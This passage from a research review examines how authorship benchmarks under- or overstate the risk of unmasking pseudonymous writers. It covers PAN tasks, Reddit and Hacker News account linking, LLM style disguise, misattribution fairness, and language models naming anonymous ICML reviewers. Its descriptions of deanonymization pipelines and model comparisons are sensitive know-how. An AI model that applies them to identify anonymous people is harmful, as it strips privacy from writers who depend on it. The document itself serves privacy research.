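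Broad topics were not enough to identify people in that test. For comparison, Lermen and colleagues adapted the Netflix attack to use only the list of communities where each user had commented. Its recall at 90% precision was close to zero, compared with 67.3% for their full system. The full system also used a far better matching method, so the gap doesn't isolate the value of detailed content. But it fits the forum example, in which knowing someone's forum narrows the search to five people but doesn't identify the right one.

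Details narrow the search much further. The paper illustrates this with invented reviews of an invented film. One candidate gives the film nearly the same rating as the query account and praises its visuals. Another gives a slightly different rating but praises the same actor in the same rooftop scene as the query account. The second candidate is the better match, because many people would give similar ratings and few would pick out that actor and that scene. A benchmark that removed all of this as "topic" would remove the evidence that identified the person.

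PAN's systems wrongly matched different authors more often when their texts had similar topics. If the query is an anonymous post about a rare illness, a system that relies on topic is likely to make its mistakes among other people with the same illness, who may have as much reason for secrecy as the person who wrote the post.

### Overlap from the test and overlap from the person

Whether a shared topic makes a score misleading depends on why the texts share it. Sometimes researchers create the overlap by cutting one essay into pieces or taking both texts from one discussion. An attacker comparing a pseudonymous account with a named one would rarely have two halves of the same essay, so this overlap inflates the score. In other cases, the writer discusses the same profession, illness or football club under both names. An attacker would have that clue too, so a test that removes it understates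 the risk.

Lermen and colleagues tried to remove only accidental topic overlap by leaving a one-year gap between the two halves of each Reddit history, so that the halves would not discuss the same news or temporary circumstances. Lasting interests could still appear in both halves, although people might not carry all of them over to a separate account.

The forum example shows how much the resulting scores can differ. Suppose each of the hundred authors has a second account under their real name. Thirty of them use the same forum for both accounts, the other 70 use a different forum for the second, and each forum again has five of these second accounts. The topic-only system now finds the right account for 20% of the 30 people and none of the 70, or 6% overall. It would have scored 20% on a benchmark that split each original account in two, and 1% on one where all hundred candidates wrote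 about the same subject.

Topic matters more when the system can also recognise style, because a shared topic narrows the pool of candidates, as the city did for the Washington blogger. Suppose each wrong candidate has a 0.02 chance of outscoring the true author on style. Among a hundred candidates who all write about gardening, the true author ranks first 14% of the time. Now suppose a gardener posts about gardening under both names, and the attacker searches only the five named accounts in the gardening forum. The true author then ranks first 92% of the time, so the topic-controlled score of 14% greatly understates this person's risk.

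An attacker who used this shortcut on all hundred people would find about 28 of them, twice as many as with style alone. But the right account would be missing from the shortlist for 70 of them, and a system that could not abstain would name the wrong person each time. Topic helps most when the attacker has an independent reason to think that the writer has the same interest under both names.

The best test of a person's risk depends on how carefully they separate the subjects they discuss under each name. A topic-controlled score is a better guide for someone who opens an account to discuss one secret and never mentions it elsewhere. If someone complains about the same employer and commute under both names, a test that keeps the content is closer to the real risk. Researchers could run both tests on the same people and report both scores to show how much of a system's success depends on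 subjects a writer could avoid.

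## Changes of genre, platform and time

The same person can write very differently in different genres, even on the same subject. A student writing an essay has a marker to satisfy and time to revise, so she uses long, complete sentences and avoids contractions. She opens an e-mail to her tutor with a greeting and ends it with thanks. In a forum comment, she may skip the greeting, drop the capitals and reply in half a sentence. If an attacker has only her essays, a system trained on them will rely on habits that her comments lack.

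Genre is the kind of text, and topic is its subject. Someone who reviews a western and then a musical for the same newspaper changes topic but not genre. If she also texts a friend about the western, only the genre changes.

*Overview of the Authorship Verification Task at PAN 2023* (Stamatatos, Kredens et al., 2023) includes samples of the same people's speech and writing. One student, describing breakfast in an interview, says "erm" and "like" every few words. In e-mails, the same student apologises for lateness and ends with "Many thanks". Written language is usually more formal than speech, with a larger vocabulary and more complex syntax. A transcript also has the transcriber's spelling and punctuation instead of the speaker's. Some habits, such as a regional word or a repeated grammatical mistake, may survive a change of genre. But someone who always writes "whilst" in essays may not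 use it in text messages.

### PAN's essays, e-mails and text messages

After two years of fan fiction, PAN's organisers switched to texts that differ in purpose, audience and formality. *Overview of the Authorship Verification Task at PAN 2022* (Stamatatos, Kestemont et al., 2022) describes a test that used texts by 112 native English speakers aged 18 to 22, half of them for training and half for testing. Every pair combined two of four types of text: essays, e-mails, business memos and text messages. The same person wrote both texts in half of the 10,478 test pairs. The organisers joined short messages to give systems more text to compare, and replaced the names of people and places with tags.

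Seven teams entered, and the best team's system, built on the language model T5, scored 0.587 overall. A simple comparison of four-character sequences did slightly better, at 0.600. The year before, the winning system scored 0.955 on fan fiction.

Even these low scores overstate how well the systems told authors apart. A program that gave every pair a probability of 0.501, without reading either text, would have got only half the pairs right but scored about 0.594, more than the best team. It would have scored this high because, when half the pairs match, F1 gives 0.667 to a system that calls all of them matches, and PAN's version of the Brier score gives 0.75 to one that always stays close to 0.5. The four-character baseline behaved much like this, labeling 9,199 pairs "same author" and 17 "different authors". One team's system labeled every pair "different authors" and scored only 0.350,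 although it was no worse at telling the pairs apart than the program that always gives 0.501.

AUC gives no credit for a constant answer, and the best AUC was 0.598, not far above guessing.

The organisers also ran the three best systems from 2021 on the 2022 test. All three had scored above 0.93 on fan fiction, but they scored between 0.306 and 0.360 on the new test. O2D2, the 2021 winner, labelled only ten pairs "same author". Its threshold had already worked poorly when Brad and colleagues tested it on new authors and fandoms, but its AUC was still about 0.90. On the 2022 test its AUC was 0.513, close to chance, so no threshold would have made it accurate.

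### How much of the drop comes from genre

Several things changed along with genre.

| | Fan fiction, 2021 | Four types of text, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Texts in a pair | two stories from different fandoms | two different types of text |
| Average length | about 21,000 characters | from 601 (text messages) to 10,117 (essays) |
| Training pairs | more than 350,000 | 12,264 |
| Names in the texts | kept | replaced with tags |
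| Best team's overall score | 0.955 | 0.587 |

The smaller training set probably hurt the neural systems, but it can't explain the whole drop. The four-character baseline uses training data for little more than finding common sequences and setting thresholds, yet its AUC was only 0.546, compared with 0.780 for a similar baseline on fan fiction in 2020.

Text length is harder to rule out, since even the essays were half as long as the fan-fiction passages. But within the 2022 test, pairs with more text weren't easier. The table gives the AUC for each combination.

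| Pair | Average characters | Four-character baseline | Best team |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-mail and text message | 2,323 and 601 | 0.585 | 0.613 |
| Memo and e-mail | 1,042 and 2,323 | 0.509 | 0.606 |
| Memo and text message | 1,042 and 601 | 0.525 | 0.582 |
| Essay and e-mail | 10,117 and 2,323 | 0.514 | 0.570 |
| Essay and text message | 10,117 and 601 | 0.540 | 0.568 |
| Essay and memo | 10,117 and 1,042 | 0.474 | 0.545 |

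The best team did worst on the three combinations that included an essay. Its language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, which may have left much of each essay unused. But the baseline has no such limit, and it also did better on pairs of an e-mail and a text message than on pairs of an essay and an e-mail. One explanation is that students write to friends in much the same way by e-mail and by text, but write essays differently. The evidence is weaker for the rarer combinations, such as an essay and a memo, which had only 186 pairs.

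Removing names probably lowered the scores too, because names give clues to topic and the fan fiction texts had kept them. Stamatatos and colleagues, presenting the 2022 results, suggested overfitting, overly complex models and problems with the test split as other possible causes. To isolate the effect of genre, researchers would have to compare scores on two e-mails by one of these students with scores on an e-mail and an essay by the same student, with all texts cut to the same length. The PAN test never paired two texts of the same type, so researchers can't tell from its results how many of the lost points are due to genre.

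The 2023 task removed one of these complications, because most pairs had texts of similar length. It kept the essays and e-mails and added interviews and transcribed speech, again with 56 people for training and 56 for testing. Everything except the essays averaged between 2,300 and 2,600 characters. Scores were low again for all 27 runs from eleven teams, and a comparison of character sequences was again close to the best. One of the organisers' baselines, trained only on the written texts from 2022, did slightly better than a very similar system that a team had trained on the 2023 data. Training on the right genres therefore didn't help much, at least with so little data.

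### Blogs, tweets and newspaper articles

Researchers knew of the problem before PAN addressed it. Overdorf and Greenstadt (2016), in *Blogs, Twitter Feeds, and Reddit Comments*, found that the best methods of the time attributed 83.5% of texts correctly when the known and disputed writing came from the same platform, but only 34.3% when they came from different platforms. Platforms differed in several ways at once, since tweets were limited to 140 characters, blog posts could be any length, and Reddit comments were usually replies.

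The VALLA benchmark gave a milder result. *On the State of the Art in Authorship Attribution and Authorship Verification* (Tyo, Dhingra and Lipton, 2022) tested attribution on two small collections, CMCC and a set of *Guardian* articles. The table gives accuracy averaged over authors, so the most prolific don't dominate.

| Collection and method | Ordinary test | New topics | New genres |
|---|---|---|---|
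| CMCC, 21 authors: short sequences | 86.5% | 82.5% | 84.1% |
| CMCC, 21 authors: BERT | 60.3% | 49.2% | 45.2% |
| *Guardian*, 13 authors: short sequences | 100% | 86.9% | 87.2% |
| *Guardian*, 13 authors: BERT | 84.2% | 75.6% | 75.6% |

The method based on short sequences of characters and parts of speech lost only two points on CMCC when the genre changed, no more than when the topic changed. But its task was easier than the one at PAN. It was trained on more than 20,000 words by each author, then chose from a short list of those authors. PAN's systems had to compare one text with another, both by people whose writing was not in the training data.

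The design that won PAN's 2020 and 2021 tasks, trained on fan fiction and then on CMCC, identified the right author for only 5.6% of texts in new genres, compared with 4.8% for guessing. It scored only 16.3% on the ordinary test, so the change of genre explains just part of its poor performance. Tyo and colleagues warn that both collections are small, and they expected BERT to overtake the simpler method if it had more text. All of these methods are now old, and their scores are weak evidence of what a current system could do.

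### Searching across genres with language models

PAN's neural systems were trained on either a lot of fan fiction or a small amount of the right kinds of text. In *Cross-Genre Authorship Attribution via LLM-Based Retrieve-and-Rerank*, Agarwal, Barry and colleagues (2025) trained language models on documents by 197,559 authors from eight sources, including news, books, Reddit and product reviews. For each author, they used the two documents least alike in subject.

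Their system searches in two stages. A retriever turns every document into an embedding and finds the 100 candidates closest to the query. A reranker then reads the query together with each candidate, scores how likely the two are to share an author, and reorders the list. Reading two documents together is more accurate than comparing their embeddings, but too slow for a whole pool.

The test data come from HIATUS, a research programme of the American intelligence agency IARPA. Volunteers or contractors for such a programme can supply writing by one person in several genres, which is rare on the web. In the first HIATUS test, each query was by someone who had also written in at least one of four other genres. One query explains how to make a curtain tie-back, and the document by the same person is a news article about earthquakes in Turkey and Syria. The pool also contains an article about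 war reporting and instructions for making a rug, both by other people. A system that matches documents by subject would choose one of those instead.

The table shows how often at least one document by the right person was among the top eight results. Agarwal and colleagues describe the pool as tens of thousands of authors, but by their own counts it has about 16,000 for the longer texts and 2,600 for the shorter ones.

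| System | Longer texts, about 16,000 authors | Shorter texts, about 2,600 authors |
|---|---|---|
| SBERT, which compares meaning | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| LUAR | 7.2% | 18.2% |
| SADIRI, an earlier cross-genre system | 26.0% | 34.0% |
| New retriever alone | 42.1% | 59.9% |
| New retriever and reranker | 48.3% | 68.4% |

On the same longer texts, success rose from 7.2% with LUAR to 48.3% with the new system. A low cross-genre score may therefore reflect the system more than the difficulty of recognising someone in another genre, so PAN's 2022 results offer writers little reassurance. The retriever also improved with size, from 27.5% at 0.6 billion parameters to 42.1% at 12 billion. HIATUS forbids using its data in closed models such as GPT, so the test can't measure how well the strongest commercial models would do.

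The scores for the shorter texts are high partly because that test had fewer candidates and more right answers. The people who wrote its queries had written about 17 documents each, compared with seven or eight in the other test. Only 37 people wrote the queries, so a few distinctive writers could have raised the average considerably.

Every query had a match in the pool, and the system had no option to abstain. Ranking the match in the top eight also does not identify the author. The mean reciprocal rank for the longer texts was 0.311, so the top result was right for at most 31% of queries. The test may also have accidentally made the search easier. People wrote the matching documents specially for HIATUS, while almost all the wrong candidates came from websites. A system that could recognise the specially written documents would have only a few hundred left to consider.

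But the training also discouraged the system from using evidence that would help an attacker. In one version, the researchers trained the reranker to distinguish the right document only from wrong ones that resembled the query. Its success rate on the longer texts fell to 34.8%, lower than that of the retriever alone. Because the two documents by each author were always on different subjects, the reranker had learned to give low scores to anything similar to the query. The final version avoided the worst of this because its training included other kinds of wrong document. But the training still included no two texts by one person on the same subject, so the system's score is a poor guide to the risk for someone who writes about the same subject, such as beekeeping, under two names.

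### A year between posts

People's writing also changes with time, as do their jobs, homes and interests. Lermen and colleagues split Reddit users' histories with a one-year gap and tested whether a system could still recognise the users across it. The 5,000 queries came from before the gap, and half of the 10,000 candidates were decoys.

The full system identified about a third of the users when 99% of its names had to be right, which means roughly 1,670 right names and 17 wrong ones. The last stage decides which names to trust by running a tournament among the proposed matches. In each round, a language model compares matches two at a time and picks the more plausible one. After 15 rounds, the system has ranked all the matches from most to least convincing.

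A ranking like this needs thousands of queries, so, as Lermen and colleagues point out, it isn't feasible for an attacker with a single target. The one-third figure is therefore an estimate for someone who processes accounts in bulk. An attacker with one target could still search for candidates and have a model choose among them, but would need another way to judge whether the choice was right.

The experiment doesn't show how much protection a year gives, because every user had the same minimum gap. It also tests lasting facts more than lasting style. The system summarised each half as a list of distinctive traits likely to hold from one year to the next, such as a profession or a home city. Most people keep those for longer than a year. A system that relied on punctuation and sentence structure might do better or worse after the same gap.

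### A main account and a separate one

Lermen and colleagues say their test resembles linking an abandoned account to a new one, or a main account to an alternative one. The first comparison is better, because someone who forgets a password and opens a new account has no reason to stop mentioning her job or change how she writes. Both accounts are on Reddit, so the genre stays the same too.

Someone who opens a second account to keep a secret behaves differently there than on their main account. Suppose a nurse mentions her job, her home city of Leeds and her beekeeping in both halves of her main account. If one candidate in 200 is a nurse, one in 100 lives in Leeds, one in 500 keeps bees, and these facts are independent, the chance that anyone else among 10,000 candidates fits all three is about one in 1,000. Now suppose she opens a second account to write about her divorce and mentions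 only that she is a nurse. About 50 other candidates fit that description. A test on the two halves of her main account would greatly overstate the risk that someone could identify her from the second account.

The year's gap can instead make the test underestimate the risk. Many people use two accounts during the same period, and they may complain about the same cancelled train under both names on the same evening. The gap removes such coincidences from the test, so for a careless person with two active accounts, the test may be harder than the real search.

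So the one-third figure could be too high or too low for a given writer, but it is probably too high for people who deliberately keep their accounts apart.

### From a LinkedIn profile to a forum

Genre does not seem to be the main obstacle to matching accounts. LinkedIn profiles list jobs and qualifications for employers, while on Hacker News the same people argue about programming languages. The system still matched more than half of them at 90% precision, a far larger share than in the film test, where both halves of each account consisted of Reddit posts.

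The LinkedIn attack succeeds because its extract stage turns both the comments and the job history into short biographies, which removes most of the difference in genre before the search begins. Style can add a clue if the summary mentions it, but an employer's name means the same thing in a comment as in a job history.

A style-only system would have had little to work with in the LinkedIn profiles, since a list of job titles contains few sentences. It could have scored close to zero on someone whom the biographical search found easily. Even a perfect cross-genre test of style would therefore understate the risk to a writer who has mentioned a former employer, a university and a city in different comments over the years.

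Biographical details help the attacker only if the writer reveals them. The 36 people from the career-advice community had also posted their LinkedIn pages, but the web-search agent identified only a quarter of them. Lermen and colleagues think this is because many of them discussed software engineering in general terms. After the researchers removed direct identifiers, those users' comments contained no employers, projects or credentials to set them apart.

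## Which writers end up in the test data

Researchers can check an identification only if they already know who the writer is. A test with known answers therefore can't include people who keep a pseudonym completely separate from their real name.

Leaving out users who don't link to their real names creates a lot of uncertainty. Suppose that 5% of a forum's users link to their real names, and a system identifies 67% of those users after researchers remove the links. If it could identify none of the other users, its success rate for the whole forum would be about 3%. If it could identify all of them, the rate would be about 98%. The test result is consistent with both rates, so any estimate for the other 95% depends on how they differ from the people in the test.

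### Substitutes for people in hiding

One solution is to find people who have linked their own accounts, then delete the links. Lermen and colleagues did this with Hacker News users who gave a LinkedIn address in their bio, Reddit users who had posted their LinkedIn pages to get career advice, and academics whose Reddit usernames contained their real names. For the Hacker News profiles, a language model removed names, personal websites, social media handles and code repositories that directly identified the user. It replaced unusual project names with general descriptions, but kept universities, colleagues' names, local cafés, ages and hobbies.

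Scores for people whose bios link to LinkedIn are probably higher than they would be for most pseudonymous writers. These people expect readers to know who they are, so they have little reason to avoid mentioning a former employer, and deleting the link afterwards doesn't remove such details. But editing out identifying details can also make the test too hard. A careless pseudonymous writer might name the small software project she founded, and a real attacker could search for it, but the attacker in the test would see only a general description.

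Lermen and colleagues found few people who had linked their accounts, which is one reason they also split single Reddit accounts in two. Splitting doesn't require anyone to have revealed a name, so the test can include people who value their privacy. The score is still likely to be too high, because the person who wrote both halves had no reason to keep them apart. In the time-split test, the researchers discarded 83 users because a language model flagged their comments as inappropriate and refused to summarise them. They are too few to affect the score much, but they may have had more reason than most to keep two accounts separate.

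Most older benchmarks take novels, newspaper articles, e-mails and student essays by named authors and hide the names. These authors had no reason to disguise their style or leave out facts about their lives, which makes them easier to identify than a careful pseudonymous writer. But researchers often remove useful clues along with the names, as PAN's organisers did in 2022. The score can therefore overstate the risk for a writer who hides these clues and understate it for one who doesn't.

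Occasionally, someone has a record of who wrote a set of anonymous texts. Desai and colleagues tested models on 15,136 anonymous reviews from ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference. One of the researchers had been a programme co-chair, so he could check the answers without showing the reviews to his colleagues. The reviewers had expected their names to stay hidden from the authors under review. But people who review for ICML have usually published research under their own names, so this test also leaves out people with little public writing.

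### Hacker News users and interviewed scientists

Lermen and colleagues' web-search agent identified 67% of the Hacker News users at 90% precision, but only 27% of the interviewed scientists at 82% precision. The agent cost one to four dollars per profile to run.

The scientists had told an AI interviewer how they used AI in their research. Anthropic published 125 of these interviews, and the researchers selected 33 of them. The table compares the two tests.

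| | Hacker News | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| People | 338 users who linked to their LinkedIn pages | 33 scientists who discussed their past research |
| Text | Comments and stories from a whole account | One interview |
| Who removed identifying details | The researchers, using a language model | Anthropic, before publication |
| How the researchers checked a name | Against the LinkedIn page | By comparing the person's academic profile with the transcript |
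| Right names | 226 | 9 |
| Wrong names | 25 | 2 |
| No name | 86 | 22 |

A whole account usually contains far more text than one interview, so the lower rate for the interviews doesn't show that scientists are safer than Hacker News users or that Anthropic's redactions worked better. The 22 interviews without a name also include some in which the model refused the task, and an attacker might find a model that refuses less often.

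The way names were checked may have raised the identification rate for the interviews. A wrong name would have counted as right if nothing in the transcript contradicted it, which could easily happen with two scientists from the same laboratory. On Hacker News, a wrong name counted as wrong however well it fitted the profile. If two of the nine names accepted for the interviews were wrong, recall would fall from 27% to 21% and precision from 82% to 64%.

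The identification rate also depends on which interviews the researchers selected. The nine scientists the agent identified are 27% of those the researchers tried to identify but only 7% of everyone in the collection. Nobody knows how many of the other 92 the agent would have identified. Scientists are also unusual in having published papers that describe their projects and name the people behind them. A nurse who described a difficult shift would have no such paper. Tianshi Li had already identified 6 of 24 scientists in the same collection by having language models match their projects to papers.

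Even with these problems, the interviews are closer to a real attack than the Hacker News test. The participants' names were already missing from the published text, so the researchers did not have to create the anonymity themselves. The Hacker News result is a more reliable measurement, but it applies to people who had chosen to be identifiable.

### Does the rate of wrong guesses carry over?

Lermen and colleagues accept that their tests may overstate recall for ordinary accounts. They still expect a similar rate of wrong guesses on those accounts, because a well-calibrated attacker would make no guess when a profile contained too little information.

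Lower recall alone can reduce precision, even if every writer has a page for the agent to find. On Hacker News, the agent gave a wrong name for about 7% of users, and its precision was 90%. If it gave a wrong name for the same share of ordinary writers but identified only 10% of them correctly, its precision would be about 57%.

The agent's own results are a rough test of the argument. The last column of the table shows how often the agent gave a wrong name for the people it did not identify correctly.

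| Group | Wrong names, share of everyone | Wrong names, share of those not identified |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit academics | 5 of 25 (20%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| Hacker News users | 25 of 338 (7%) | 25 of 111 (23%) |
| Interviewed scientists | 2 of 33 (6%) | 2 of 24 (8%) |
| Reddit career-advice users | 1 of 36 (3%) | 1 of 27 (4%) |

The agent gave wrong names for 20% of the academics and 3% of the career-advice users. The groups are small, but a gap at least this large would occur by chance only about 4% of the time if the true rates were equal. The academics' profiles still contained research interests and institutions, which could fit several people in the same field. Many of the career-advice users had written too generally to suggest anyone in particular. These results support the idea that the agent abstains when profiles are vague, but not that it guesses wrong at the same rate for every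 group.

The last column points to a bigger problem, which is that every Hacker News user in the test had a LinkedIn page. The agent could avoid giving a wrong name by finding the right person, but for a writer with no identifiable page, it can only abstain or be wrong. Among the Hacker News users it failed to identify, it gave a wrong name for 23%, about three times the overall rate. That isn't an estimate for people without a page, because the agent may have failed on these users precisely because their profiles were vague. But it shows why the overall rate, measured on people who can be found, may be too low for people who can't. Researchers could test this by blocking every page that names the true person and counting how often the agent names somebody else.

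The argument also assumes that the attacker is well calibrated, but an attacker must set the confidence threshold using people whose identities are known, and O2D2's threshold worked poorly on new authors and fandoms.

The larger tests don't show whether the error rate carries over from one group of writers to another, because Lermen and colleagues report each test at its own 90% precision level. At that level, the system wrongly matched about 6% of people in the LinkedIn test and 1% in the film test. To test this, researchers would have to choose a threshold on one group and count the wrong matches it produces on another.

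### Writers who disguise their style

These tests also leave out people who deliberately change how they write. Brennan, Afroz and Greenstadt (2012) asked participants to try to avoid their usual style (obfuscation) and, separately, to copy another writer's (imitation). Both reduced the accuracy of the attribution systems of the time to around chance. Participants tended to use simpler language when hiding their style. Such a disguise takes effort, and a pseudonymous writer would have to keep it up in every post.

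In *Defending Against Authorship Attribution Attacks with Large Language Models*, Wang (2025) tested whether a language model could do this work. The dissertation begins with a dispute over an anonymous review of the games company Machine Zone on Glassdoor, where employees rate their employers. The company sued the reviewer and asked Glassdoor for identifying information, but an appeal court sided with Glassdoor.

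Wang simulated what would have happened if Machine Zone had used stylometry instead, with 17 authors who had each written about 6,500 words. A classifier that counted common grammatical words, such as "is" and "that", ranked the true author of a withheld text first. After software translated the text into German and back into English, the classifier ranked the true author third, so an employer willing to question the top three candidates would still have reached the right person.

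In the main experiments, Wang rewrote texts with five language models, including GPT-4o and three small models that can run on a personal computer. Simply asking a model to write differently brought attribution accuracy close to chance while largely preserving the meaning. The small models did better than the larger commercial ones, and adding a persona or sample texts to imitate often made the disguise worse.

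Desai and colleagues found much less protection. They asked Gemini 4 Argon, a Google model, to make each author's style harder to identify while keeping the content. Argon and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 then tried to name the author without a candidate list. The table gives the share of authors they named correctly, averaged over two rewrites of each text. The private reviews came from six researchers who volunteered their own.

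| Texts | Model naming the author | Before rewriting | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private peer reviews | Both models | 40.7–41.2% | 14.9–15.6% |
| Public peer reviews | Both models | 20.8–23.5% | 14.8–15.2% |
| Reddit comments | Opus 5.5 | 16.8% | 10.4% |
| Reddit comments | Argon | 10.0% | 6.9% |
| Stories | Argon | 18.6% | 15.8% |
| Research papers | Opus 5.5 | 34.7% | 31.4% |

Rewriting the text cut the attribution success rate by more than 60% for private reviews, but by only about 10% for research papers. It also gave well-known writers little protection. For 34 stories whose writers Opus 5.5 rated as very familiar, it identified the writer of 32 before rewriting and an average of 27.5 afterwards.

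The two studies tested different attackers. Wang's attacker had a complete list of candidates and software trained to recognise their style, and Wang assumed that the writer had already removed personal details. Changing the style therefore removed most of what the software could use. The models in Desai and colleagues' study also used the content and whatever they had learned about the author in training.

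A faithful rewrite keeps the content, including clues to who wrote it, such as a reviewer's citation of their own work. Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model that Desai and colleagues tested, identified the reviewer for 80% of the public reviews that contained such a citation but only 17% of those that didn't.

The odds of a correct random guess also differ between the two studies. In Wang's 17-author example, a random guess would be right 6% of the time. With no candidate list, it would almost never be right, so identifying 10.4% of Reddit users after rewriting is far better than chance. The studies also used different texts and rewriting models, which may explain part of the gap. Running both attackers on the same rewritten texts would show how much of the gap comes from the attacker.

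Leaving out texts that people wrote with AI raises a test's score. Pangram, a program that detects AI-generated text, flagged 770 of the 1,559 public reviews that Desai and colleagues collected. The models named the right reviewer for only 1–4% of the flagged reviews. Opus 5.5 identified 15% of reviewers with all the reviews included and 28% with the flagged ones left out. The 28% figure is a better guide for reviewers who write their own reviews, and the 15% figure is better for the whole group.

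The flagged reviews were harder to attribute than the human reviews that Argon had rewritten, possibly because AI had supplied some of the ideas as well as the wording. The reviewers who used AI may also have appeared less often in the models' training data.

### Who gets named by mistake

If a writer disguises their style well enough to avoid identification, a system that must name someone will name the wrong person. Benchmarks usually count this as one error, regardless of who is named. But if most of these errors name the same few people, those people face a much greater risk of false suspicion than the overall error rate suggests.

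Alipoormolabashi, Patel and Balasubramanian (2025), in *Quantifying Misattribution Unfairness in Authorship Attribution*, proposed a way to measure this, the Misattribution Unfairness Index. It compares how often each candidate appears on a shortlist with how often they would appear if everyone had the same chance:

E = k × queries / candidates, rounded up

Index = sum of each candidate's appearances above E / (k × (queries − E))

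Here, k is the length of the shortlist and E is the expected number of appearances per candidate. Candidates who appear E times or fewer add nothing to the sum.

Suppose a system shortlists two of the same ten candidates for each of ten texts, and none of the candidates wrote any of the texts. The shortlists have 20 places, so E is 2. If every candidate appears twice, the index is 0. If the same two people appear on every list, each has eight extra appearances, and the index is 16 / (2 × 8) = 1. If Ana appears on eight lists, Ben on four, and the other eight people on one each, Ana has six extra appearances and Ben has two, so the index is 8 / 16 = 0.5.

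The researchers tested five embedding models, including MPNetAR, which they had trained to recognise authors. The table shows how often each model put the right author in the top eight, and its unfairness index for shortlists of ten.

| Model | Reddit: right author in top 8 | Reddit: index | Blogs: right author in top 8 | Blogs: index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBERT | 15% | 0.31 | 61% | 0.36 |
| LUAR | 82% | 0.12 | 97% | 0.26 |
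| MPNetAR | 40% | 0.17 | 96% | 0.23 |
| StyleDistance | 9% | 0.15 | 68% | 0.22 |
| Wegmann and colleagues' model | 8% | 0.09 | 45% | 0.14 |

A model that is good at finding the right authors may still spread its mistakes unevenly among them. LUAR was best at finding bloggers but had the second-highest unfairness index for blogs. Wegmann and colleagues' model had the lowest index on both collections but was the worst at finding the right author.

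Small differences in the index are hard to interpret, because random shortlists would not be perfectly even either. The formula gives an E of 3 for the Reddit test, which had 111,396 candidates and 25,000 queries. Random shortlists would then score about 0.14, which is higher than LUAR's score. But the paper's figures for its worst cases fit an E of 4 better, and random shortlists would then score about 0.05.

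The extreme cases are stronger evidence. 54 Reddit users each appeared in LUAR's top ten more than five times as often as expected. If the shortlists had been random, almost certainly no user would have appeared that often. With SBERT, one Reddit user appeared 39 times as often as expected.

The people most often ranked too high were those whose embeddings were closest to the average of all the candidates' embeddings. A writer near that average tends to be close to any given text, just as someone who lives in the middle of a town tends to be close to a randomly chosen address. Alipoormolabashi and colleagues didn't study what these writers have in common, so their results don't show whether age, dialect or any other personal trait raises the risk.

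On both Reddit and the blogs, writers who were easy for the models to identify tended to be further from the centre than those who were hard to identify. A writer near the centre may therefore be harder to identify from their own texts but more likely to be suspected of writing someone else's. Recall measures only the first effect, so it can make such a writer look safe.

The index measures shortlists, and a careful investigator or a stronger model might reject many of the false candidates before naming anyone. But in a criminal or workplace investigation, someone can be questioned just for being on the list. This can happen even to people who have never posted anonymously, if the candidate pool includes something they wrote under their own name.

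## What a language model already knows about the writer

Most of the attacks so far needed writing by known writers to compare with the query, or a web search to find some. A language model can sometimes identify a writer without either, because its training data may include the writer's work. Training exposure is how much of a person's writing a model was probably trained on. It can be thousands of pages for a popular novelist or a busy forum user, but it is close to nothing for most people.

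### Memorising a text and recognising its writer

Suppose a benchmark contains a 2009 post from a gardening blog, and the system has to name the blogger. A language model may have trained on that same post with the blogger's name beside it, so a correct answer may simply be recall. This is benchmark contamination, meaning that the training data included the test's answers. The resulting score is a poor guide to performance on anonymous texts, because nobody has published those next to their authors' names.

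Suppose the blogger writes an unsigned letter tomorrow. The model can't have memorised the letter, but it could still name her because it learned from her blog how she writes and what she cares about. An attacker could use this second ability on a text that nobody has linked to its author.

A benchmark score can mix memorisation with the ability to recognise who wrote an unfamiliar text. If a model has memorised who wrote 300 out of 1,000 old texts and can recognise who wrote 20% of the rest, it gets 440 right and scores 44%. On new texts by similar people, it would score 20%.

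Old public collections are the most exposed to this problem. The Blog Authorship Corpus and the Enron e-mails had been public for years before today's models existed, so the high shortlist rates from the tournament-style search on them may partly reflect memorization. That search matched texts with other texts, but a model that remembers two posts from the same blog could still pair them without comparing their style.

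PAN's organisers could keep the 2021 test authors out of the training data because they supplied that data themselves. Outside researchers can't inspect the training data of commercial models, but they can choose test texts that the model can't have seen, either because the texts are private or because they appeared after the model finished training.

| Query | Could the model have memorised the answer? | Could it know the writer's other work? |
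|---|---|---|
| Old post from a public blog | Yes | Yes |
| Unpublished review by a researcher with many papers | No | Yes |
| New comment by a busy forum user | No | Yes |
| Unpublished letter by someone with no public writing | No | No |

Apart from lucky guesses, a right answer in the second or third row has to come from clues in the text and from what the model knows about the writer.

A language model may have been trained on texts published after the knowledge cutoff its company states. That cutoff generally covers only pretraining, the first stage of training, and later stages can include newer material. Desai and colleagues therefore treat a text as completely safe from contamination only if it appeared after the model's release.

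### One text and no candidate list

Desai and colleagues collected 18,677 texts that were either private or recent. They removed direct clues such as bylines, biographical notes and reviewers' names, but kept indirect ones such as citations of the writer's own work. Each model then read one text at a time, with no candidate list, web access or samples of anyone's writing, and returned a name, its reasons and a confidence level.

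The researchers also had to keep the software from revealing the writer's identity to the model. In an early run with a coding tool, the model quoted the account holder's e-mail address when that person had written the text. They switched to a direct connection that didn't pass on account details, except in a few cases where they thought the account holder's identity was unlikely to matter.

The table shows how often four of the models named the right person. For papers, any co-author counted.

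| Texts | Number | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2020 reviews (private) | 15,136 | 55.4% | 48.8% | 37.7% | 22.3% |
| Six researchers' own reviews (private) | 398 | 56.0% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 9.3% |
| Language-processing papers | 120 | 46.2% | 34.7% | 31.7% | 22.5% |
| Stories | 206 | 32.0% | 19.9% | 18.7% | 22.8% |
| Reddit comments | 1,258 | 31.1% | 16.8% | 10.0% | 5.2% |
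| Public peer reviews | 1,559 | 21.4% | 15.2% | 16.9% | 13.0% |

A fifth model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, was right for 2% to 8% of the texts in each group. The ability is far from universal, so a benchmark score from one model can badly understate what an attacker could do with another.

The ICML result is the strongest evidence that models can name people from texts they have never seen. The reviews came from 3,342 people, and the conference never made their identities public. The 55.4% score allows for abbreviated first names and missing or extra middle names. With exact matching, Fable 5.2 scored 50.1%.

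The recent texts all appeared after Opus 5.5 was released on 22 September 2026. But Fable 5.2 came out about ten days after the collection ended, although Anthropic gives its knowledge cutoff as June 2026. Opus 5.5's 17% on Reddit therefore meets the researchers' strict standard for being free of contamination, while Fable 5.2's 31% falls just short.

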